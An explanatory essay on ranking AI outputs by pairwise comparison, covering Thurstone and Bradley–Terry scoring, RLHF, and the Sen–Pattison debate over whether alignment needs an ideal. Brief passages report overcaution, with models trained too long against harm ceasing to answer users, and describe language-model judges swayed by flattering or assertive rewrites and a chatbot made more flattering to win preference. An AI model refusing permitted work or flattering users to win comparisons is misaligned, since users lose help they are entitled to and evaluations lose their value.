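# Ranking AI System Outcomes by Pairwise Comparison Without a Fixed Target

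## Comparing outcomes instead of specifying a target

Pairwise comparison ranks things by repeatedly judging which of two is better. Psychologists turned it into a method of measurement in the 1920s, and AI developers now use it both to score their systems and to train them. The judgments are relatively easy to make, since someone who cannot describe the ideal answer to a question, or how an AI system should ideally behave over a year of use, can often still say which of two options is better.

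### One prompt, four replies

A user asks a chatbot whether universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would help the US economy. The question is one of nearly a thousand contested prompts in *CoVal*, a dataset by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI. Participants wrote and rated criteria for a good reply, and the researchers used a language model to help condense the criteria for this prompt to four: the reply should cite evidence from real trials, set out both sides, discuss the effect on people's incentive to work, and not imply that poorer people are lazy. Suppose a model returns these four replies.

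| Reply | Content | Criteria met (of 4) | Comparisons won (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine paragraphs on both sides, with work incentives and a dozen trials | 4 | 2 |
| B | Two paragraphs on both sides, with work incentives but no evidence | 3 | 3 |
| C | A firm "no", with trial results and an argument about work incentives | 3 | 1 |
| D | One sentence: economists disagree | 1 | 0 |

Scoring by the criteria puts A first, B and C tied, and D last. The last column shows the choices of a reader who ignores the criteria and, for each pair, picks the reply she would rather have received. She picks B over A, which she finds too long to be useful, and also picks B over C and D. She prefers A to C, and C to D. No criterion mentions length, so the scores can't reflect her reason for preferring B to A. By choosing B, she gives up the evidence that the criteria reward.

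An *outcome* is whatever a ranking orders, here a single reply. The reader is the *judge*, the person or model that makes the comparisons. Each of her six verdicts is a *pairwise comparison*, a judgment that one of two outcomes is better that doesn't measure how good either is. The four criteria form a *target specification*, a description, made in advance, of the best outcome or of the standard every outcome must meet. Her comparisons are *complete* because every pair gets a verdict (better, worse or equal). They are also *transitive* because she puts B over A and A over C, and also B over C, and the same holds for every other trio.

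In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each prompt by their own preference, while a reasoning model ranked the same replies by the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, which OpenAI calls "inherently underspecified". That model had also been trained earlier on data about human preferences, which may have raised the agreement.

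Hitzig and colleagues tested their crowd's criteria on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 judges. Individual judges preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering for about three quarters of the pairs, so disagreement among the judges probably explains part of the lower accuracy for individuals. Still, the criteria failed to account for many of the crowd's comparisons, even though the crowd had supplied them.

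### Responses, models and rules

The outcomes people rank can be single responses, whole models, or decision rules such as the Model Spec. A method that can rank one of these may not be able to rank another.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which three models beat one another in a cycle, even though comparisons between their replies are complete and transitive. Each reply has a quality from 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. Model X produces replies of quality 2, 4 and 9, each a third of the time. Model Y produces 1, 6 and 8 equally often, and model Z produces 3, 5 and 7. Pairing one reply from X with one from Y gives nine equally likely combinations. X wins five of them, because its 9 beats all three of Y's replies and its 2 and 4 each beat Y's 1. X's *win rate* against Y, the share of their comparisons that X wins, is therefore 5/9. Y's win rate against Z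 and Z's win rate against X are also 5/9.

This is a *cycle*, a set of comparisons that runs in a circle, and it arises even though no judge misjudged any reply. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it resembles an old puzzle about dice. All three models have an average quality of 5, so a judge who could rate replies on the true scale would report a tie. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) uses sticks and pencils to make the general point that "longer more often than" need not be transitive, even though "longer than" is.

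Rules are even further removed from single replies, because a rule covers cases that nobody has compared and some of its effects appear only at scale. OpenAI's participants judged one prompt at a time. When OpenAI reviewed changes to the Spec that their rankings suggested, it also had to consider whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, a risk that isn't visible in any single conversation. OpenAI concedes that turning judgments about conversations into a general rule "is not an exact science", and it did not take the final wording back to the participants.

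### Why compare rather than rate

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why he finds it hard to give an action a numerical score on its own instead of comparing it with another. His sense of how good an action is depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. If he spread his scores over the whole scale, they would have to be sensitive enough to give the system an incentive to make slight improvements, and also extremely consistent from one judgment to the next. These demands conflict, and any noise in the scores passes into training. Christiano expects comparison to help most early in training, when all the outputs are poor.

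The idea that "better" and "worse" can yield a measurement is much older. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, set it out in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from an inconvenience: an observer who sees the same two handwriting specimens on two occasions may reverse the verdict. Thurstone treated the reversals as data. Each specimen, in his account, produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and the more often the observer picks specimen 1 over specimen 2, the further apart their typical values lie. In his simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate equally and independently, the distance is

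S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂,

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed proportion. If the observer picks specimen 1 half the time, the distance is zero. At 76% it is almost exactly one unit, a unit being the standard deviation of the impressions. AI developers mostly use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome one score and derives every win rate from the difference of two scores.

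Thurstone did require the observer to know in advance which attribute to compare, such as weight, greyness, or the excellence of handwriting. This is much less than a target specification, since nobody has to describe perfect handwriting. But a judge told only to pick the better reply has to supply the attribute herself, and two judges may supply different ones. Thurstone later called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, and added that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

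The case for comparison holds up fairly well in experiments with human judges. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. Agreement between experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. Each expert made 612 comparisons per aspect and only 50 ratings. The extra judgments alone might have made the rankings more stable, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remains when they equalise the number of judgments.

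However, the experts compared landscapes only with landscapes and figure paintings only with figure paintings, so their comparisons could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting, or whether either deserved a 5 out of 5. To set the scale, the researchers had to go back to the ratings on which the experts agreed.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems on comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare video clips consistently than to score them consistently. They also tested which kind of data was better for training. Comparisons worked much better than scores on simulated robots, but neither was consistently better on Atari video games. Because the test used a computer's exact scores in place of human ones, it is evidence about how easily a network learns from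 each kind of data, but not about how well people produce them.

People's comparisons can also change when repeated. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people compared the same chatbot replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it fits the pattern Thurstone built on, in which judgments are least consistent when two outcomes are close together.

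When the judge is a language model, comparison can be less reliable than separate scoring. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) rewrote replies that a model judge had ranked below their rivals, making them sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts implied by separate scores. The paper's explanation is that putting two texts side by side magnifies small differences of tone. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models that have since been surpassed, so the percentages may be different for newer models. The explanation is less likely to be outdated, because a comparison directs attention to whatever differs, whether or not it matters.

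### When a best outcome exists

If comparisons over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, at least one outcome in the set is at least as good as every other. Comparison can replace a target specification only because of this logical fact.

The following procedure finds an outcome at least as good as all the others. It starts with any outcome as the champion and compares the current champion with each remaining outcome in turn, replacing the champion only when the challenger is better. The last champion, W, is better than every earlier champion by transitivity, because each one lost to its successor. No failed challenger is better than W either. W is either the champion that challenger faced or better than that champion, so a challenger better than W would, by transitivity, also have been better than the champion it faced and would have replaced it. Hence no outcome is better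 than W, and since every pair has a verdict, W is at least as good as each of the others.

Choosing among the four replies on basic income this way takes three comparisons. B replaces A, and neither C nor D replaces B. B is the best of the four, although nobody has said what a best reply would look like. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes the related argument that people can compare how just societies are without a picture of a perfectly just one.

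B is the best of the four outcomes, but all four could be bad. Two outcomes can also tie for first place. If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best one, since each may be better than the one before.

Both conditions are needed to guarantee a best element. Without transitivity, the comparisons can form a cycle, as with models X, Y and Z, where each model loses to another. A best element can still exist despite a cycle, for example if a fourth model beats all three. Cycles also arise in a single judge's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how a language model's repeated choices may come from several orderings, each consistent on its own, that produce a cycle when pooled.

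Without completeness, the procedure cannot continue past the first pair on which the judge has no verdict, and several outcomes may be left unbeaten. The judge can be made to answer on every pair, but a forced answer may not express a judgment. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models it covers. But some models favoured one option by its label or position even when both options were identical. On an index of even treatment, Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and a version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.836. Tripathi and colleagues found something similar with pairs of replies they had matched in quality. Their model judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave the two replies identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when rating them separately.

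### From comparisons to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons to train an AI system. The system, which researchers call the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing responses, generates pairs of outputs, and judges pick the better of each pair. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to score individual responses so that the scores predict the judges' verdicts. The policy then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. It is unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule for a backflip by hand, but Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Their judges could also call two clips equal, which counted half for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of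 the data. The reward model still gives both clips a score. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions by this method, judges made about 50,000 comparisons, according to the post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

A target specification at least defines success. A developer who works from comparisons has only the verdicts, and how far to trust them depends on three questions. Does a system that keeps winning its comparisons get better? When do verdicts from many judges on many prompts fit into one consistent order? And how far does that order extend beyond the pairs already compared, to pairs with no clear answer and to outcomes too far apart to compare directly?

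## Whether improvement can be judged without an ideal

A developer who keeps whichever version of a system wins each comparison never has to describe the best possible version. Political philosophers disagree about whether anyone can improve a society this way. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) framed the debate, thought philosophers should first work out what a perfectly just society would be like, a task called *ideal theory*, and only then ask what to do about the injustices of real societies. Amartya Sen argued against starting with ideal theory in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006) and at greater length in *The Idea of Justice* (2009).

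### Sen's paintings and mountains

Sen argues that a picture of the perfectly just society is, in the political philosopher Valentini's words, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for comparing two societies.

Sen argues by analogy that judging improvement doesn't require an ideal. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, reports Sen's example of someone who can judge a Picasso worse than a Van Gogh without any notion of a perfect picture. In another version, reported in Outlook India's *Doing Justice*, the choice is between a Van Gogh and a Dalí, and the merits of the Mona Lisa don't help settle it. Sen also argues that knowing Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help determine whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

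Knowing the best option is not enough to rank the others either. In Sen's example, a person who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red. Options can also fall short in different respects. Suppose the best possible reply to a question would score 10 for accuracy and 10 for clarity. This doesn't settle whether a reply with 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity is better than one with 6 and 8. To compare them, a judge has to weigh accuracy against clarity, which she can do without thinking about the perfect reply.

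Some comparisons do depend on a best case, so the analogies don't prove that justice works like height. One forgery of the Mona Lisa is better than another if it looks more like the original, and a judge who has never seen the original can't tell which is better. An AI system that learns by imitating an expert's answers has a standard of this kind, but judges who pick the better of two replies have no original to compare them with.

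According to Kamm, Sen accepts that comparison may leave some pairs of options unranked, and he wants societies to remove injustices that people can recognise. His argument therefore supports judging that a particular change is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee a complete ranking or that a series of improvements will lead to the best option.

### Preference training as a test case

Cameron Pattison, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, applies this debate to AI. Early AI researchers wrote explicit rules, so anyone who wanted a system to act morally had to settle the moral principles first. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) argues that language model developers have largely stopped settling principles first. Their judges choose the better or less harmful of two replies, and nobody describes a perfectly just AI system. The developers also patch failures after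 release, write policies that mostly list what a model must not do, and expect to revise them. The version published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026 calls the record of these methods "rare, high-stakes evidence against the priority of ideal theory".

Not everyone describes the methods this way. *Reversing the Logic of Generative AI Alignment* criticises both reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI for often relying on high-level ethical principles fixed in advance. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model judges and revises replies according to a written list of principles. Pattison also discusses this method, but he doesn't count the list as an ideal. It originally had 16 principles, which Anthropic's researchers said they had chosen in an ad hoc way, and none of them describes perfect justice.

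Both descriptions can be accurate. Developers who train on comparisons usually have no description of the best outcome, but many have written standards, which are also target specifications. Pattison's evidence therefore shows that developers can work without an ideal, but not that they can work without any target specification.

### Why closeness to an ideal misleads

If societies were like forgeries, one society would be more just than another exactly when it deviated less from the ideal. Pattison calls this the *ideal deviation structure*, a term he takes from the philosopher Jacob Barrett. (Pattison's draft says that the more just option "deviates further", which reverses the meaning. His argument requires "less".)

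According to the *second-best objection*, an option can resemble the ideal more closely and still be worse. The name comes from economics. Barrett (2020) explains in *Social Reform in a Complex World* that a market can be efficient only if it meets several conditions. As he reports, the economists Lipsey and Lancaster proved that a market that fails two of these conditions can be better for some people, and worse for nobody, than one that fails only one. In Pattison's political example, citizens of a perfectly just society might have nothing to hide from one another, but a government that abolished privacy today wouldn't make its society more just.

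His example from AI is fairness through unawareness, a metric that counts a model as fair if it doesn't use protected attributes such as race, gender or disability. A model that ignores these attributes seems closer to the ideal, because in a just world they would make no difference. But postcodes and names carry much of the same information, and a developer who deletes the attributes can no longer use them to find and correct unfair patterns.

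A hypothetical bail decision shows how such a model can do harm. Among defendants with a certain criminal record, three quarters are men, 40% of whom would reoffend if released, and one quarter are women, 20% of whom would. A model that ignores sex assigns all of them the average risk, 35%. If the court detains everyone whose assigned risk is above 30%, it detains the women too, though their actual risk is 20%. It would release them if the model took sex into account. The model that ignores sex therefore treats these women worse, even though it is closer to the ideal.

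Pattison thinks this objection applies much less to preference training, because its judges don't start from a theory of perfect justice. He is right that they don't measure distance from an ideal, but a reward model can mislead training in a similar way even if no one regards it as an ideal. Pattison himself reports that models stop answering users when developers train them too long to avoid harm, since refusals rarely cause harm. The refusals score well on the one thing the training rewards, and the system becomes less useful.

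A defender of ideals could reply that the bail example measures the wrong kind of distance. Perhaps what matters in a just society is that courts detain nobody needlessly, and on that measure the model that uses sex is closer to the ideal. This reply saves the ranking but leads to the *redundancy objection*. If needless detention is the right measure, the court can estimate how many people each model would needlessly detain and choose the model with the lower number, without referring to a perfect society. The same problem arises when philosophers select the ideal. If they call a society ideal because it best combines freedom and equality, they can compare actual societies directly by how well they combine the two.

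*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (Crooked Timber, 2010) replies to Sen that comparisons still need an ideal, because someone has to decide how much each principle counts and whether one generation should make sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society. These decisions are unavoidable, but an ideal doesn't settle them. In the earlier example, the perfect reply scores 10 for both accuracy and clarity, whether accuracy matters twice as much as clarity or half as much.

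Pattison draws more from the redundancy objection than it supports. He suggests that aggregated small preferences can replace much of the deliberation that used to produce conceptions of justice. But an ideal is redundant only once someone has identified what matters, and a collection of verdicts doesn't show what that is. The reader who preferred the two-paragraph reply on basic income did so because the other reply was too long, but a developer who saw only her choices would have to guess her reason.

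### Stopping at a lower peak

A. John Simmons, a political philosopher who defends Rawls's approach, has a different reason for wanting an ideal. He warns that correcting one injustice at a time may "stall" or "permanently block" progress towards overall justice (quoted in Barrett).

Philosophers often explain the worry by picturing mountains, where height stands for justice and the highest peak is the ideal. Someone who only ever walks uphill may end up on a minor summit, from which every path leads down. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus examined this picture in detail in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. As Gaus (2018) describes it, a climber may have to go down for a while to get closer to the highest peak, so a society that pursues the ideal may have to become less just on the way. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains what Gaus called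 "The Choice", between fairly certain improvements nearby and the pursuit of an ideal. Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray* reports that Gaus found Sen more right than wrong, because an ideal can require people to leave obvious injustices alone, or even to make things worse.

Barrett identifies two causes of the problem. He calls the first *combinatorial complexity*, which means that the effect of two changes together isn't the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a chatbot answers medical questions by listing possible causes, and its developer is considering two changes. Change x makes the chatbot ask about the user's medical history first, and change y makes it commit to a single recommendation. The judges don't know the values in this table, but their comparisons are consistent with them.

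| Version | Asks about history | Commits to one recommendation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | 5 |
| x alone | Yes | No | 4 |
| y alone | No | Yes | 4 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 8 |

Change x alone wastes the user's time, because she answers all the questions and gets the same list. Change y alone is reckless. With both changes, the chatbot does roughly what a doctor does. A developer who tries one change at a time finds that the original beats each changed version, and so keeps the original, which is worth 5. The judges made no mistake, but the developer never showed them the version with both changes, which is worth 8. If they compare it with the original, they pick it, without needing an idea of the perfect medical chatbot.

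Barrett's example has the opposite pattern. Generous welfare programmes might improve justice, and so might open borders, but the two together might overload the programmes. Suppose the original arrangement is worth 5, each change alone 6, and both together 3. Someone who adopts one change and then compares the second with the new arrangement will reject it and stay at 6. A company could miss such a conflict if two teams each test a change against the original, both changes win, and the company releases them together without comparing the combination with any alternative.

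A developer can't propose every combination of changes. With 20 optional changes, 20 versions differ from the original in one respect and 190 differ in two, but there are 1,048,576 versions altogether. The developer therefore needs some idea of where to look. An ideal might provide one, but so might a hunch that asking questions and giving firm advice should be combined, and the hunch requires much less knowledge.

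Preference training doesn't add whole features one at a time. A policy produces varied replies, and some may happen to include both changes. Even so, it can get stuck. In a simplified model, the chatbot asks about history in a share p of its replies and commits to a recommendation in a share q, independently of each other, and the reward model gives each reply its value from the table. The average score is then

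V = 5 − p − q + 5pq.

Increasing p slightly raises the average only if q is above 1/5, and increasing q slightly raises it only if p is above 1/5. If one chatbot starts with both shares at 0.1, its average is 4.85, and training that makes small improvements pushes both shares towards zero, a peak where the average is 5. If another starts with both at 0.3, it has the same average, but the same training pushes both shares towards one, a higher peak where the average is 8.

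A real language model has more freedom, since it can learn to make recommendations only in replies that also ask about the user's history. To learn this from its own replies, it must produce some that do both. In the simplified model, these make up one reply in 100 when both shares are 0.1, and one in 10,000 when both have fallen to 0.01. As training continues in the wrong direction, judges therefore see fewer of the replies that would reverse it.

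### Steps that close off better ones

Barrett's second cause is *transitional complexity*, in which one change makes a later one harder or impossible. For example, even if welfare programmes and open borders worked well together, opening the borders first might reduce public support for the programmes. He says a change can have this effect by creating interest groups that then defend it, which he calls lock-in, or by provoking a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did.

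Suppose a company can change its chatbot, which now has a value of 5, in one of two ways. Making it more flattering would raise the value to 6 immediately. Making it more candid would leave the value at 5 for a year, while users got used to it, and then raise it to 8. Once users have become attached to the flattery, they abandon any version without it. A judge who compares the flattering chatbot with the present one correctly picks the flattering one, but if the company follows her verdict, it can no longer reach 8. Showing her the candid chatbot as it would be after a year doesn't solve the problem. She would prefer it to both of the others, but the company wouldn't learn from her verdict that adopting flattery now rules it out.

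The judge could instead compare whole courses of events, such as 6 from now on against 5 for a year followed by 8. This is still a pairwise comparison and requires no ideal. But someone has to predict both courses before she can compare them, and the comparison is only as reliable as the predictions.

Simmons takes such cases as a reason to keep the long-term goal in view. Barrett agrees that solving one problem at a time is too short-sighted, but he doesn't think an ideal can correct this. Supporters of an ideal would have to know which arrangements people could ever bring about, which of these is most just, and which steps lead towards it. He relies partly on Gaus's argument about how errors grow. People can correct their predictions about existing institutions by checking them against what happens. They can't do this for untried institutions, so a mistake about one part carries over into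 predictions about every part connected to it. Predictions about the distant future have a similar weakness, because each one builds on those before it.

Barrett would rather have societies become "better at getting better". They should be able to try many solutions, keep those that work, drop those that fail, and learn from both. A developer who followed this advice would prefer reversible changes and would count what it learns from a change as part of that change's value. Judging which of two changes leaves more options open also requires some prediction, but over a much shorter period than predicting a route to the ideal.

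### Pattison's replies and the room he leaves for ideals

Pattison responds to the objection about local peaks, including Barrett's two kinds of complexity, by arguing that the ideal itself will change. As AI systems take on more responsibility, people will discover new problems and revise their view of what a good system would be. Theorists must then either give up the fixed destination that was the main attraction of an ideal or hold developers to an outdated plan.

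This is a good reason not to accept large losses now for the sake of a distant ideal. It doesn't help the developer of the medical chatbot, whose one-step comparisons stop at 5 whether or not the ideal changes. Comparisons can also go out of date, because new conditions that change what people should want from an AI system may reverse verdicts that judges gave a year ago. A developer can revise an ideal just as it can collect new comparisons, so what matters is how much it has already given up pursuing the old ideal.

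Pattison also questions the picture of the mountain range. He thinks AI developers are less like climbers looking for the highest peak than like people trying to get out of a pit with many ways out. They pay people to provoke a model into its worst behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and then train the model to avoid that behaviour. Developers need to recognise terrible replies to do this, but a theory of perfect ones would add little.

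The reply is convincing as long as the worst outputs are common. A chatbot that helps with arson becomes better when it stops, whatever the ideal chatbot would be like. However, a model that refuses every request also avoids the worst outputs. Judges who compare only for harm have no reason to prefer a useful model to one that refuses everything, so they need some idea of what else makes a reply good. The medical chatbot poses a similar difficulty, since its original version might cause no serious harm and still be worth 5 when 8 was possible. Critics of ideals can also hold one without noticing. *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2018) argues that Gaus does this, because the Open Society he favours resembles the ideal theories he wants to dismiss.

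Pattison cites steady improvement since the first language models as support for his view, although the strength of that support depends on how well developers have measured the improvement. He also allows that ideals may become useful for long-range planning, positive aims such as users' well-being, and deep moral conflicts.

Pattison argues for long-range planning because a series of small improvements could bring short-term gains but damage people's prospects later. This is Barrett's transitional complexity, and dealing with it certainly requires a longer view. But Barrett thinks ideals are least reliable here, because this problem requires the longest predictions. Pattison concedes that the ideals people adopt for this purpose will probably be flawed. If so, it is safer to use them as a source of options to consider than as a reason to accept a loss that is certain.

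Pattison thinks a system that has learned only what to avoid may neglect positive aims such as well-being or equality. But comparisons don't have to be about harm. The reader of the four replies on basic income was choosing the most useful one. She may lack an account of what well-being consists in. Such an account would help her judge which of two replies does more for a user's well-being, and it wouldn't have to describe a perfect life. Here the redundancy objection applies to Pattison's own proposal.

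Moral conflict is a harder case. *Paper in AI & Society* (MINT, 2025) summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI and crowdsourcing all fail where reasonable people disagree about morality. They argue that these methods neither give enough reason to believe a controversial output is right nor make it politically legitimate. Pattison suggests that developers could refer to human rights, or to Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. But people who disagree about the outputs may also disagree about these principles. An ideal can make a developer's decisions more consistent, but it gives people who reject the ideal no reason to accept those decisions.

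### Preferences as the wrong basis

The argument so far has assumed that a reply is better if judges prefer it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They identify four ideas behind much current work. The first is that people act more or less as if they were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise the expected value of such a function. The third is that a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible. The fourth is that it is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

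They object that people form preferences from reasons and values, so a record of someone's preferences leaves out why she holds them. Her preferences may also change or vary by situation, and her values may not fit on a single scale. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. If most judges preferred a cruel joke to a kind one, a reward model trained on their choices would score cruelty higher, and the method would not treat this as an error. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions the common assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values.

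Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on. For example, a student who asks a tutoring system for help with an essay the night before it is due may prefer a finished essay to three questions about her argument. A good tutor would ask the questions, so the finished essay would rank lower if she compared the two replies as the work of a tutor rather than by what she wants.

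This is a serious objection to treating preferences as the measure of a good system, but it doesn't rule out pairwise comparison. A judge can say which of two replies is better tutoring, just as she can say which she would rather receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the aim for a general assistant as the "normative ideal of a good assistant", but Sen's point applies here too, since someone can recognise the better of two assistants without being able to describe a perfect one. The judge does need to know what the role is for, so the wording of her instructions matters.

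The instructions also depend on why the developer is asking her. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for judges' verdicts. Judges may extend the designers' own views about what the outputs should be, provide independent evidence about moral, social or other facts, or have their own authority over the outputs. A judge who is extending the designers' views should put her own taste aside, whereas one with authority may be entitled to follow it. If the developer only tells her to pick the better reply, she has to guess which role it wants her to take.

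## How win counts become scores

Suppose judges compare two versions of a chatbot, A and B, on 100 prompts and prefer A's reply 70 times. They also compare B with an older version, C, and prefer B's reply 60 times out of 100. Nobody compares A with C, but the Bradley–Terry model gives each version a score, and those scores predict that A would beat C 77.8% of the time.

### One score for each outcome

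The model uses odds, the number of wins for each loss. A's odds against B are 70/30, or about 2.33, and B's odds against C are 60/40, or 1.5. The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so A's odds against C are 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5. At 3.5 wins for each loss, A would win 3.5 of every 4.5 comparisons with C, or 77.8%.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this assumption to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good and show that the whole model follows from it. The derivation is simpler with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Let L(A, B) be the natural logarithm of A's odds against B. The assumption then becomes

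L(A, C) = L(A, B) + L(B, C).

Now take C as a reference point, and define A's score s_A as L(A, C) and B's score s_B as L(B, C). Rearranging the equation gives L(A, B) = s_A − s_B, so the log-odds for any pair are the difference of two scores. Converting log-odds back into a probability gives the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It equals 50% when the scores are equal and approaches but never reaches 100% as A's lead grows. In the example, A scores 1.25, B scores 0.41 and C scores 0.

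Rankings often show these scores as Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The conversion is

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds) ≈ 174 × (s_A − s_B).

A is therefore about 147 points above B, and B is about 70 above C. Adding the unrounded gaps, 147.2 and 70.4, puts A about 218 points above C. A 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead to 76%.

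The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, predicts a 78.2% chance that A beats C. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results. Both assume that one number can summarise each outcome, and that assumption matters much more than the choice of curve.

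### What the prediction assumes

One argument for multiplying odds relies on comparing A and C through B. Someone ranks A and C by picking at random one verdict on A and B and one on B and C. If A beat B and B beat C, she ranks A above C. If both verdicts went the other way, she ranks C above A, and otherwise she reserves judgment. She ranks A first with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and C first with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, a ratio of 3.5. Hamilton and colleagues report that Jech, who made this argument in 1983, thought it led to the "one and only one correct way" of comparing records in an incomplete tournament. They find this a little bold, with reason, since the procedure uses only how A and C fare against B, and they may fare differently against each other.

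Careless judges alone can cause this. Suppose half the judges choose at random, while the careful half prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Together they produce the observed win rates of 70% and 60%. If odds multiply for the careful judges, they prefer A to C 95.5% of the time. But the careless half still split evenly, so A's overall win rate against C is 72.7%, about five points below the prediction. The error is larger for the cycle of models X, Y and Z from the first section, where X beats Y 5/9 of the time and Y beats Z equally often. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that X beats Z 61% of the time, but X actually wins 44% of the time.

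The 200 verdicts on A, B and C can't reveal such an error, because two score differences can match any two win rates exactly. The prediction also assumes that both sets of comparisons used similar judges and prompts. If judges compared A with B on programming and B with C on poetry, the results are weak evidence of how A compares with C on either.

Weaker assumptions give less precise predictions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes strong stochastic transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C is at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. On this assumption, A beats C at least 70% of the time. Some statisticians doubt that even this holds in practice, and assume only that A beats C at least half the time. Going from "at least 50%" to 77.8% therefore depends on the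 model. Even if the model is right, with 200 comparisons a standard 95% interval for A's win rate against C runs from about 66% to 86%.

### Fitting the scores

A developer with many outcomes usually has more win rates to match than scores to adjust, so no set of scores matches them all. The usual solution is *maximum likelihood*. For any proposed scores, the model gives the probability of the exact verdicts that the judges returned, and the developer chooses the scores that make this probability as high as possible. This is the same as maximising

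ℓ = Σ w_ij × ln P(i beats j),

where w_ij is the number of times outcome i beat outcome j, and the sum covers every pair in both directions.

Suppose judges now compare A with C 100 times, and A wins 65. No scores can reproduce all three win rates, because if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60%, A would have to beat C 77.8% of the time. Maximum likelihood gives a compromise in which A beats B 65.2% of the time, B beats C 55.2% and A beats C 69.8%. Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the maximum likelihood scores always make each outcome's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A won 70 + 65 = 135 comparisons, and its expected total is 65.2 + 69.8 = 135. For a given number of comparisons between each pair, the scores depend only on these totals, not on which opponents each outcome beat.

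No simple formula gives the best scores, so a computer finds them by repeated correction. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford described a method that uses strengths, which are e raised to the power of each score. Every outcome starts with a strength of 1. To update an outcome's strength, the method divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two strengths, adds up the results, and divides the outcome's wins by that total. A's new strength is 135 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.35, and C's is 0.75, so A is 1.8 times as strong as C. After more rounds the ratio settles at 2.31, which puts A about 145 Elo points above C. *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley-Terry models* (Hunter, 2004) gives conditions under which a broad family of such methods reaches the unique best scores.

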